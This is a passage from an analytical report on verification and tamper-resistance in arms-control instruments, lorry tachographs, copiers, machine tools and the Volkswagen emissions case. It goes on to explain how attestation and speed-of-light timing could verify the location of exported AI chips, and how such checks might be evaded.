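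The arithmetic holds only if the inspectors would recognise a rigged copy when they dismantled it. Otherwise, the owner can rig all ten. Joint manufacture helps by letting both sides watch the parts go in, but neither is likely to make its own microchips for the purpose. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a different approach, in which the inspectors make the bubble detectors and record how each one scatters laser light, so that they could recognise a substitute. The owner can destroy a random sample to check for anything hidden inside.

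A chip is much harder to check than a tube of bubbles. Kowitt and colleagues judge that current methods cannot rule out undeclared circuits among millions of transistors with features about 50 nanometres across, which are too fine for X-ray imaging to resolve. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so an inspector can use it to photograph the circuits through the back of a bare chip without destroying it. The picture can show the size and position of large blocks, such as memory, but the light's wavelength, about 1,000 nanometres, is too long to resolve individual modern transistors. Infrared imaging could resolve the circuits of the 6502, whose features are about 8,000 nanometres across.

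Electron microscopes can show much finer detail, but inspectors usually have to strip the chip layer by layer first, which destroys it. They would then have to show that the scanned layout matched the declared design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this matching as an unsolved research problem. The problem affects proposals for processors that would guard AI chips, and it leaves a Chinese buyer with no easy way to dispel a suspicion about an American chip.

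### When a hidden function remains possible

An inspector who cannot rule out a hidden function gains little from a better detector. Let *h* be the probability that the instrument contains an override that the owner can trigger, and let *β* be the probability that an honest instrument would pass a fake. The chance of a green light for a fake is then

*h* + (1 − *h*)*β*.

If *β* is 1 per cent and there is no override, a fake passes one time in a hundred. If the inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance of an override, the figure rises to 10.9 per cent. Reducing *β* to 0.1 per cent would lower it only to 10.1 per cent. Measuring the same item again with the same instrument would not help much either, because an override that worked once would probably work again.

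Trial runs cannot prove that an instrument is trustworthy. It might give the right answer for a thousand test sources and still respond to a signal known only to the owner, such as a faint extra source of radiation inside the container. MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of which tests an owner would allow on site. Trial runs also cannot assure the owner that the instrument won't leak secrets, and the owner has more to lose because it cannot take back a warhead design once the inspectors have it.

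The inspectors can still combine the green light with evidence the owner would have to falsify separately, such as seals on the container, camera records of its journey from the missile and intelligence about the factory. In the British and Norwegian exercises, continuous custody of the item and a co-operative host raised the inspectors' confidence, while vague or inconsistent information lowered it. But the checks are less independent than they look if the owner supplied the equipment for all of them, as it did inside the secure area in Norway.

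## Lorries, copiers and machine tools

Transport authorities are in a stronger position than warhead inspectors because they can require every lorry to carry an approved instrument, decide which workshops may fit it, and stop lorries to examine it. In the European Union, heavy lorries have a speed limiter, which restricts use by keeping the lorry below a set speed. They also have a tachograph, which serves as a verification feature by recording the lorry's speed and distance and the driver's hours at the wheel.

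### Speed limiters

A 1992 EU directive first required speed limiters on the heaviest lorries and buses. The EU reasoned that an engine strong enough to climb hills could also drive a lorry on a level road faster than its brakes and tyres could safely handle. Hansard's *HC Deb 25 February 1992 vol 204 c481W* (1992) records a British minister's answer that the directive would limit heavy lorries to 56 miles an hour (about 90 kilometres an hour). In 2002 the EU extended the requirement to lighter lorries and smaller buses.

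A limiter compares the lorry's speed with one fixed number. It uses no information about the driver, the load or the road, so there is little to dispute, but it also doesn't stop a lorry from driving through a village at 85 kilometres an hour.

The benefits are hard to measure. Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013), written for the European Commission, found no clear effect in the few available records of traffic speeds. Accident statistics gave no clear evidence either, mainly because the data were poor. The researchers then modelled traffic with and without limiters and estimated that the directive prevented about 50 deaths a year and 9 per cent of fatal motorway accidents involving heavy vehicles. They called these results indicative because the model relied on assumed speeds. Their interviewees did not see fraud as a problem, although studies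 from outside the EU did.

Regulators still have to check whether each limiter works. In 2000, Commercial Motor reported that Britain had trained 103 examiners to test limiters at the roadside and was considering adding a check to the annual lorry test. The tachograph offers another way to check, because it records the lorry's speed. If a lorry has held 100 kilometres an hour on a flat road, its limiter is probably set too high or not working.

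### How a tachograph produces evidence

Lorry drivers in the EU must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires the tachograph to warn the driver before and when continuous driving time reaches this limit, but the lorry keeps running. An engine that cut out at the limit could leave a lorry stranded in a tunnel. With only a warning, a driver can continue for ten minutes to reach a lay-by and explain the tachograph record to an inspector later.

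The instrument has two main parts. A motion sensor at the gearbox produces a signal as the lorry moves, and a unit in the cab turns the signal into speed and distance. Drivers insert a personal smart card so that the unit can attribute the driving to them.

A dishonest haulier might try to substitute another sensor or feed the unit a false signal. To prevent this, an approved workshop pairs the sensor with the unit when it installs the equipment. The two devices use secret keys to confirm each other's identity, then encrypt the signal between them. The workshop also seals the vulnerable connections, including the one between the sensor and the gearbox, and puts its own mark on the seals. Copies of the stored data carry a digital signature that reveals any later change, as the nuclear inspectors' camera pictures do.

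The haulier owns the tachograph but may not repair or recalibrate it. Only approved workshops may do that, and the tachograph records which one did the work. An approved workshop must also inspect it at least every two years. If somebody has to break a seal to repair the lorry, the lorry must carry a written statement of the time and reason, and a workshop must replace the seal within seven days.

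A signature shows that the tachograph recorded a particular speed, but not that the speed was right. The tachograph calculates speed from the sensor's pulses, using a calibration figure for the number of pulses per kilometre. If that figure is 10 per cent too high, a lorry travelling at 99 kilometres an hour appears to be doing 90. A limiter that takes its speed from the tachograph would repeat the error, so comparing the two devices would not reveal it. An inspector needs a separate measurement of the lorry's speed.

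### Satellite positions and roadside readers

Newer "smart" tachographs have a second source of movement data. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023) explains that the first version, compulsory in new vehicles since June 2019, compares the motion sensor with satellite positioning. If the sensor shows a lorry parked for two hours while the satellite signal shows that it has moved 150 kilometres, the tachograph records a "vehicle motion conflict", which gives an inspector a reason to look at the sensor.

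Satellite signals can also be false. The second version of the tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, can authenticate signals from Europe's Galileo satellites. Galileo's authentication service was not ready in time, so manufacturers first sold units that a workshop would have to upgrade later. According to Fleetpoint's *Tachograph rules change*, new goods vehicles have needed the full version since December 2025. Vans of more than 2.5 tonnes on international hire work have needed it since July 2026.

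The tachograph stores the lorry's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving, rather than continuously. The second version also stores it at border crossings and wherever the driver loads or unloads. The regulation forbids storing other positions permanently, and it allows personal data to be used only to check compliance with a list of transport laws.

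Smart tachographs can also send data to a roadside reader while the lorry is moving. The first version sends 19 items, including the number plate, the current speed and a series of yes-or-no answers, such as whether anybody has driven without a valid card in the past ten days. The second version adds driving times. Inspectors need an official card to decrypt the message, and they must delete the data within three hours unless it points to manipulation or misuse. Hauliers must tell their drivers that remote reading is possible.

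The European Union also ruled out automatic fines based on a remote reading. An inspector has to stop the lorry and check it before any decision about a violation, since a power interruption could come from either a disconnected cable or a flat battery. The remote reading helps the inspector choose which lorries to stop.

Bulgaria began using readers of this kind in early 2026. Darik News' *Контрол на пътя* reports that the country's road transport agency had seven antennas and inspected 108 lorries and buses over two days. It found 27 violations, 15 of them involving tachographs or drivers' hours. The agency concluded that the antennas had made its checks considerably more effective. However, without results from random stops on the same roads, these figures do not show how much the antennas helped.

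### Fraud with tachographs

Nobody knows how common tachograph fraud is, because inspectors count only what they find. The European Commission's 2011 impact assessment reported about 300,000 offences concerning recording equipment in nine million roadside checks during 2007 and 2008, or roughly 3 per cent. British authorities informally reported fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 per cent of their checks. The British rate may be higher because Britain had more fraud, or because its officers were better at choosing lorries and examining them. Britain used 258 officers, while France used 3,500 and Germany 5,937. A study cited by the Commission attributed the British force's performance to good training and equipment.

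The Commission also assumed that 2 per cent of the fleet, or 45,000 vehicles, were in breach of the tachograph rules. The arithmetic is doubtful, because the Commission equated 5 per cent of the same fleet with 180,000 vehicles, which would make 2 per cent 72,000.

European police and inspection bodies told the Commission that about 40 per cent of tachograph fraud involved drivers' cards, and that about 30 per cent of tachograph offences involved interference with the sensor's signal. Pairing and encryption do not address card fraud, because when a driver borrows a colleague's card, the tachograph records the lorry's journey accurately but under the colleague's name. Some drivers obtained extra cards by reporting theirs lost or stolen, and national authorities did not always answer each other's queries about which cards were valid.

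Tachograph seals were weaker than the regulations implied. The EU had set no minimum standard for them, some were easy to forge, and fakes were on sale online. Some inspectors did not know which parts needed seals, so hauliers sometimes sealed exempt parts to avoid wrongful fines. Since the end of February 2022, workshops have had to fit independently certified seals to smart tachographs.

The workshops had to be monitored too, particularly those owned by the hauliers whose lorries they calibrated. A research report cited by the Commission estimated that about 30 per cent of workshops for the older, paper-disc tachographs had been involved in fraud. Audits rarely caught them, but Dutch inspectors had a better method. They sometimes asked for a second calibration immediately after the first and compared the results.

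Later figures do not show whether the newer instruments have reduced fraud. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) counted about 3.03 million offences against the drivers' hours and tachograph rules in 2021 and 2022. Recording equipment offences made up 12 per cent of these, up from 9 per cent of a smaller total in the previous two years. This category combines faulty equipment, misuse and deliberate manipulation, and better detection could explain some of the increase.

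Tachograph manipulation still occurs. Transport Online's *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf* (2026) reports that Austrian police stopped a Polish lorry driver on the Tauern motorway on 3 November 2026 on suspicion of manipulating his driving and rest records. They found 34 infringements, took a deposit of several thousand euros and did not let him drive on.

### Copiers that refuse banknotes and printers that leave dots

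Colour copiers became good enough in the 1980s and 1990s to worry central banks. Manufacturers responded by adding one feature that restricted use and another that provided evidence, but told customers little about either.

Many copiers will not reproduce banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that a colour copier was reacting to a pattern of five small rings printed on euro notes and those of several other currencies. A group of central banks later supplied a separate detection system to makers of image-editing software and printers, who adopted it voluntarily.

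Most locks have trouble telling a forbidden use from a permitted one, but a copier's block on copying banknotes largely avoids this problem. Central banks design the notes, so they can print a mark on them for copiers to recognise. Hardly any honest customer needs a full-size colour copy of a banknote, so the block rarely inconveniences the owner. A central bank can also test the block by buying a copier and trying to copy a note, without asking the manufacturer how the detector works.

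Many colour laser printers and copiers leave evidence on every page in the form of yellow dots, each about a tenth of a millimetre across. The dots are almost invisible on white paper but show up under blue light and magnification. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, decoded the pattern from one series of Xerox printers. The repeating grid of 15 columns and 8 rows encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, with some positions used to detect errors. Police with a forged note could ask the manufacturer who had bought that printer.

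The dots do not prevent forgery, and they identify a machine rather than a person. A library printer could have hundreds of users in a week. The date and time help only if the printer's clock is right and somebody recorded who used the printer.

The main objection was that buyers had not consented to the dots. They had generally not been told about them and had no setting to turn them off, and the code appeared on political leaflets as well as on forged money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that no American law stopped the government from using the code to trace documents unrelated to counterfeiting. In 2008 the European commissioner for justice, Franco Frattini, told the European Parliament that identifying people in this way could violate their right to privacy.

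The concern about other uses was realistic. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a leaked American intelligence report, and outside analysts read the printer's serial number and the time of printing from the dots. Court papers suggest that investigators instead found the source, Reality Winner, through agency records showing that six people had printed the report and through her email contact with the news site. But the dots could have exposed a source who had left no other evidence.

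Secrecy may have helped the police catch careless forgers, but the code could not deter people who had not heard of it. Publicity then gave forgers a reason to look for ways around the dots. In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden published a method of obscuring them. The tachograph has held up better because drivers have always known about it, and its security depends on keys, seals and inspections rather than secrecy.

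### Machine tools that lock after a move

A five-axis milling machine can cut a blade for an airliner's engine or a part for a missile, so many governments require export licences for the most precise models. Some Japanese makers, including DMG Mori, fit a relocation detector that senses when someone moves the machine. The controls then lock the machine until the maker has checked the move and unlocked it.

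Exporters have strong reasons to want a detector, which lets them give their governments some assurance about what happens after delivery. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, after describing them to the licensing authorities as simpler models. When the sale became public in 1987, the chairman and the president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned, and the US Congress imposed sanctions.

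The detector is mainly a restriction by the four tests applied earlier to the vault, but it can also produce evidence. An owner who wants to use the machine again has to contact the maker, which reveals the move. If the owner never calls, they may have given up on the machine or found somebody else to restore it. A geofenced chip would run only inside a permitted area, whereas this machine can lock after any move, whether across a workshop or across a border.

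A detector set up after installation would not have caught the Toshiba machines, because they went to the Soviet shipyard that the seller had intended to supply and were not moved later. It might have helped more with Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of precision measuring machines. After Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, international inspectors found one of the company's machines there. Mitutoyo had exported it to Malaysia, and had understated the accuracy of its machines to avoid licensing. But the maker controls the release, so the protection would have depended on a company that was already deceiving its own government.

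Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, journalists and researchers have traced Japanese, German and Taiwanese machine tools to Russian arms manufacturers, often through intermediaries in other countries. These cases show that export controls can be evaded, but they provide less evidence about relocation detectors, because many older machines have none and public accounts seldom establish whether a diverted machine had one or how its new owner got it running. A detector also cannot reveal that an approved buyer is making weapon parts on a machine that has never moved.

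### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In lorries and machine tools, regulators mainly worry about the owner. In the Volkswagen case the manufacturer cheated, and most owners had no idea.

American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, with the wheels on rollers and the driver following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that harm the lungs, in this test. The engine software recognised the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced their effect on the road.

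The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. The university's engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They connected the exhaust pipes to portable instruments in the cars, then drove in Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills. They also took the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

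The results, which they published in May 2014, compared each car's emissions of nitrogen oxides on the road with the American limit:

| Car | On the road |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on some hilly rural driving |

Both Volkswagens met the limit when the California Air Resources Board tested them on rollers, so their equipment was probably not broken. The BMW's results showed that a diesel car could largely comply on the road, and that the portable instruments did not always read too high. Three cars were too few to draw conclusions about a whole fleet, and the measurements did not reveal the software, but they gave regulators a discrepancy that Volkswagen had to explain.

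Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted using the hidden software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States and, by Volkswagen's count, about 11 million worldwide.

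Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more passes, as with a rigged warhead detector. The engineers succeeded because they used instruments they controlled and drove in conditions that the software did not treat as a test.

### Mandates, cross-checks and inspectors

The tachograph has benefited most from a legal mandate. Every haulier covered by the rules needs one, so hauliers gain nothing by choosing a manufacturer that leaves it out, and a missing tachograph is already an offence. Makers of relocation detectors lack this protection, because a buyer may find a second-hand machine or another supplier without the device. Copier manufacturers managed without a general legal mandate because there were few of them and they had reason to keep central banks content. A mandate does not prevent cheating, however, as Volkswagen cheated on mandatory tests.

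Independent cross-checks exposed what the mandatory instruments missed. The satellite signal, the Dutch second calibration and the portable exhaust instruments each gave inspectors a measurement that the suspected cheat had not supplied. A cross-check is much less useful when both measurements depend on the same part, as when a limiter and a tachograph use one calibration figure.

Somebody must then examine the discrepancies, and European capacity to do so has been shrinking. According to the European Commission, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 in 2019–2020 to 17,081 in 2021–2022, and their analysis equipment fell from 13,031 units to 8,336. Six member states checked less than the required 3 per cent of drivers' working days. Inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 working days checked at company premises, compared with 2.11 at the roadside. The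 Commission takes this as evidence that company visits are more efficient, but the rate may also be higher because inspectors choose to visit companies they already suspect.

Enforcement also depends on legal powers. According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a member state may not punish a tachograph offence committed in another country, even if its own officers discover it. The officers should instead inform the state where the haulier is established, which has to decide whether to act.

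Evidence can be lost if an inspection is delayed. The European Commission described cases in which French police found evident signs of fraud on lorries they had stopped at night, but no workshop could examine the lorries until the next day. Unless the police immobilised the lorry, the driver had all night to remove the evidence.

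## How a chip proves its identity and location

An AI chip can identify itself with a secret key that it never reveals. The chip uses this key to sign a statement about its identity and configuration, called an attestation. The attestation does not show where the chip is, so a location check also measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation relies on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers that belong to one chip. The private key stays inside the chip. The maker vouches for the matching public key in a certificate that anyone can read. A verifier can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but not to make signatures.

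When the chip starts up, it loads firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It computes a hash of each piece, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software even slightly. According to the documentation for *cgpu-attest*, an open-source checking tool by doflink, the resulting report contains a hash for every firmware component. Nvidia says its chips have checked that their start-up firmware is genuine since the Volta generation, and that the later Hopper generation, which includes the H100, added the on-chip root of trust and the recorded start-up that attestation needs.

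The verifier then sends the chip a new random number. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* tells customers to generate one 32 bytes long, which allows too many possibilities for an owner to prepare answers in advance. The chip signs this number together with its hashes. Replaying an old answer, as in the vault example, fails because that answer contains an old number.

Finally, the verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values that genuine firmware should produce. Nvidia creates these reference values when it builds the firmware, and its online attestation service compares them with the chip's report and returns a pass or a fail. If an owner changed the firmware to ignore a location request, for example, its hash would no longer match.

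The security company Census Labs tried the process on Google cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 chips, and the main steps worked as expected. A pass shows that the firmware is the version Nvidia issued, but not that this version is free of flaws or hidden functions. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the main processor and the Nvidia chip together. Using another company's service still requires trusting Nvidia, because any such service depends on information about what a genuine Nvidia chip should report. The US government may be willing to trust an American manufacturer on this, but a Chinese owner has less reason to.

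### From a signed answer to a distance

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends the random number and starts a clock. Engineers call such a server a landmark. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back. So

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose the landmark for the 4,000 chips outside Kuala Lumpur is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. If one chip answers in 5 milliseconds, it can be no more than 300 km/ms × 5 ms ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres from Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal would need more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back, so the chip is not in Shenzhen. This conclusion holds even if the owner is dishonest or the cables are poor, but only if the landmark's clock and position are right and the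 answer came from that chip.

The same answer cannot show that the chip is still in the building, or even in Malaysia, because a circle of 750 kilometres around Singapore also includes much of Sumatra. If the chip answered a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in half a millisecond, it would have to be within 75 kilometres of that landmark.

Light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A verifier who assumes that the signal went by fibre can reduce the 750-kilometre limit to 500, but an owner with a radio or laser link might then keep the chip farther away than that without being detected. The 750-kilometre limit holds for any link, because no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum.

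Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 kilometres to the bound. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the chip near Kuala Lumpur would answer in 25 milliseconds, and the circle would grow to 3,750 kilometres and include Shenzhen. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but only if it were sure the owner could not make the chip sign faster.

Satellite positioning is far more precise and works well enough for lorries, but the walls and metal racks of data centres block the signals. Ordinary GPS signals are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment.

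### Why a slow answer proves little

A fast response is good evidence that a chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow response may mean that the chip is far away, that the network is congested, or that the owner is deliberately delaying the response.

Ordinary internet traffic often produces slow responses even when nobody is deliberately delaying them. Brass and Aarne found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. In another of their examples, data sent from Moscow to New York might pass through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and travel 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500.

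They illustrate the asymmetry with a chip sold to a Japanese company and a landmark in Osaka, using real network timings and the speed of light in fibre. If the chip is in Tokyo, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and makes it implausible that the chip is in China. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka. Both Shanghai and Tokyo are within that distance, so the regulator can neither confirm nor rule out that the chip is in China.

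For export controls, the verifier can therefore set a maximum response time and treat any chip that exceeds it as not yet cleared. Adding delay then doesn't help the owner and draws attention to the chip. Delay is more useful to a cheat when the verifier calculates the chip's position from response times at several landmarks. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays could move the estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

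Owners can remove some of the delay by using a private fibre line, which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimated that leasing one for the roughly 100 kilometres between Kaliningrad, in Russia, and Gdansk, in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Such a line cannot beat a limit based on the speed of light, but it could make a chip seem closer than it is to a verifier who assumed normal congestion when converting times into distances. This is harder to manage near borders, where the distances can be short. Light takes only two-thirds of a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back, so a verifier would need a landmark very close to the permitted site to tell Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

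Repeated measurements help reduce the effect of unintentional delays. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical outline with the same title as the IAPS paper, suggests sending about 20 signals and keeping the fastest result, because congestion can only add delay. It also suggests comparing results over hours or days before flagging a chip. It notes that most AI chips cannot run the network exchange themselves, so the server's main processor has to relay their signed answers, which adds a small delay.

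### The 2024 proposal and later estimates

Brass and Aarne concluded that chipmakers could add this kind of check through software in the near future, without new hardware. They thought several dozen landmarks would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries, and that the whole system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Their server figures are consistent with this estimate: at the top of their range, 36 servers would cost $3,000 each to install and $6,500 a year each to run, or about $810,000 over three years.

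Later estimates are higher. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware alone would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark range matches an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which appears in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Even the top figure is about a tenth of the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement budget, and Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to run the landmarks.

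A prototype also exists for the H100. Transformer reports that it used servers rented from Google, which suggests that a landmark network would not need its own buildings. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives its accuracy, so the prototype is evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, but it does not show how well the method finds smuggled chips.

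Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checks that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate three of the six location checks as highly effective: visits, surprise requests to send in a particular chip, and timed answers. Of these, only timed answers need no access to the owner's premises or hardware. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results, and the paper describes several ways to evade a timed check. It recommends using timed answers for continuous coverage and following up anomalies with video or a visit. Visiting inspectors could also request a signature from a running chip, which would expose non-working replicas.

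### How accurately the method has worked

The best measurements come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, in which Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented AI chips from cloud companies and tried to confirm that the machines were in the advertised locations.

A first test timed signals between 30 reference points and a rented machine that was supposed to be in Sofia. Each delay limited how far the machine could be from a reference point, and the smallest resulting circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. This was enough to reject nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

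The researchers then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices at registered positions. In one test, 169 devices got a reply from a machine with an Nvidia B200 chip. One reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position, so the researchers discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device received its reply in 0.79 milliseconds. For an older V100 chip, the result was within 270 kilometres, because the nearest useful device was farther away. The researchers conclude that precision depends mainly on how closely the measuring devices are spaced.

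These results are precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one district of Kuala Lumpur from another. They also come from a few machines whose operators were not trying to deceive anyone. The impossible reading shows that the verifier must check its own landmarks too. According to IAPS, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift an estimated position by about 700 kilometres. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a method designed to tolerate some dishonest measurements. In tests that focused mostly on the United States, the method located internet addresses to within 100 kilometres across a large part of the area covered.

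### Checking location without revealing it

Timing a chip's replies reveals less about its location than a satellite position does, but an owner may object to revealing even a rough location, particularly if the chips do military work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a secure device attached to the chip could time the signals without identifying itself to the landmark. The device would then send the verifier only a signed statement that the chip is in a permitted area, similar to the information barrier on a warhead detector.

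It also means that the verifier has to trust the device's clock and software. The device has to verify that the landmarks are real. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the owner of a private data centre could set up imitation Google servers inside it. A chip that timed their replies would wrongly calculate that it was close to the real servers. Having the landmarks sign their messages too would prevent this.

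Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes a less revealing method in the same article. Neighbouring systems regularly send signals to each other, so the group can detect when somebody takes one of them away. The verifier would learn that the machines are together, but not where they are. This might catch an owner who sold a few chips out of a large installation. It would have been less useful against the removal of the Gigabyte server system found in Shanghai, because its 72 chips could have kept exchanging signals after the move.

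### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses attestation and may use timing. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for running data centres. It has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia now also presents it as a way to help prevent diversion and requires some overseas customers to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips.

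The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains Nvidia chips. The agent collects data on power, temperature, errors and the connections between chips, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can save a sample of its output to see what it collects. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent also obtains a signed firmware report from each chip and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail.

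The service supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chip but offers attestation only for the last two. It can report the temperature of an H100, a Hopper chip, but cannot use a signature to confirm the chip's identity, even though the H100 can produce signed reports for other tools.

Customers see the results on a dashboard hosted by Nvidia and can download reports. They can view all their chips at once or by "compute zone", meaning machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. Accounts differ on how much Nvidia sees. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that Nvidia can see chips that turn up in forbidden regions but cannot switch them off. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. According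 to TecnoAndroid, customers can also use the service during checks to show American export-control officials what equipment they have and where it is.

It is unclear how the service establishes location. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that in December 2025 an Nvidia official described a feature that would estimate a chip's position from communication delays to servers run by Nvidia. TechInformed compared the approach to other internet-based location services and reported that it could estimate which country a chip was in. But Nvidia's technical description of the released service mentions location only in connection with compute zones and does not describe measuring delays. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location during audits. A zone could be just a label that the customer chose when enrolling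 the machines. If so, a customer could enroll a rack as "Kuala Lumpur" and run it in Shanghai, and its signed firmware report would still be valid.

Fleet Intelligence is a verification feature by the four tests applied earlier to the vault. It is weakest on the test of who can switch it off, because the customer installs the agent and can remove it. A verifier would therefore need a rule for what happens when a chip stops reporting.

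### Chips in boxes and warehouses

A chip cannot sign anything without power, so timed checks begin only after the owner has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these checks cannot detect diversion during shipping. This gap is serious because smugglers often move chips before anyone installs them. A licence could set a deadline for each new chip's first check, but the chip might be in another country long before then.

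Surprise return requests would cover stored chips as well as working ones. The US government would keep a register of exported chips, pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. If the Malaysian company had secretly sold 400 of its 4,000 chips, a request for 20 chosen at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing ones.

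Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be a small burden, because data centres already remove chips that fail. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the Malaysian company would replace about 18 chips a year anyway, and the government could lend the company substitutes while examining the requested chips. However, embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a transferred serial number. The researchers suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

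### Stolen keys and physical fingerprints

Someone with physical access to a chip and specialised laboratory equipment might be able to extract its private key. A machine in Malaysia could then use that key to answer for a chip in Shanghai. The answer would be fast and have a valid signature, so the check would not detect the substitution.

James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, replies in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia keeps the key on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. Every chip has its own key, so an owner would have to remove one from each chip it wanted to hide. This probably protects against an ordinary reseller, but it is less reassuring against a government with good laboratories. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that Nvidia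 did not design its security system to resist advanced physical attacks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends stronger physical protection for the key, which would require new hardware.

Tee and Happel instead propose identifying a chip by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their program makes the processing units on a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which the units reach it differs between chips. The maker would record these patterns before selling the chip. A landmark would later send a starting number, called a seed, that changes how the race runs, and compare the resulting pattern with the record. Using a new seed each time prevents the owner from replaying an old result.

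The researchers tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, using two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the maker's record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent.

This is encouraging for a first attempt, but 24 chips are far fewer than a maker would have to tell apart. The test also matched each answer to the closest chip already on record. A real verifier would have to notice when an answer came from a chip that was not on record, which requires a rule for how close a match must be. Tee and Happel want to know whether the patterns survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, and whether an attacker could imitate them.

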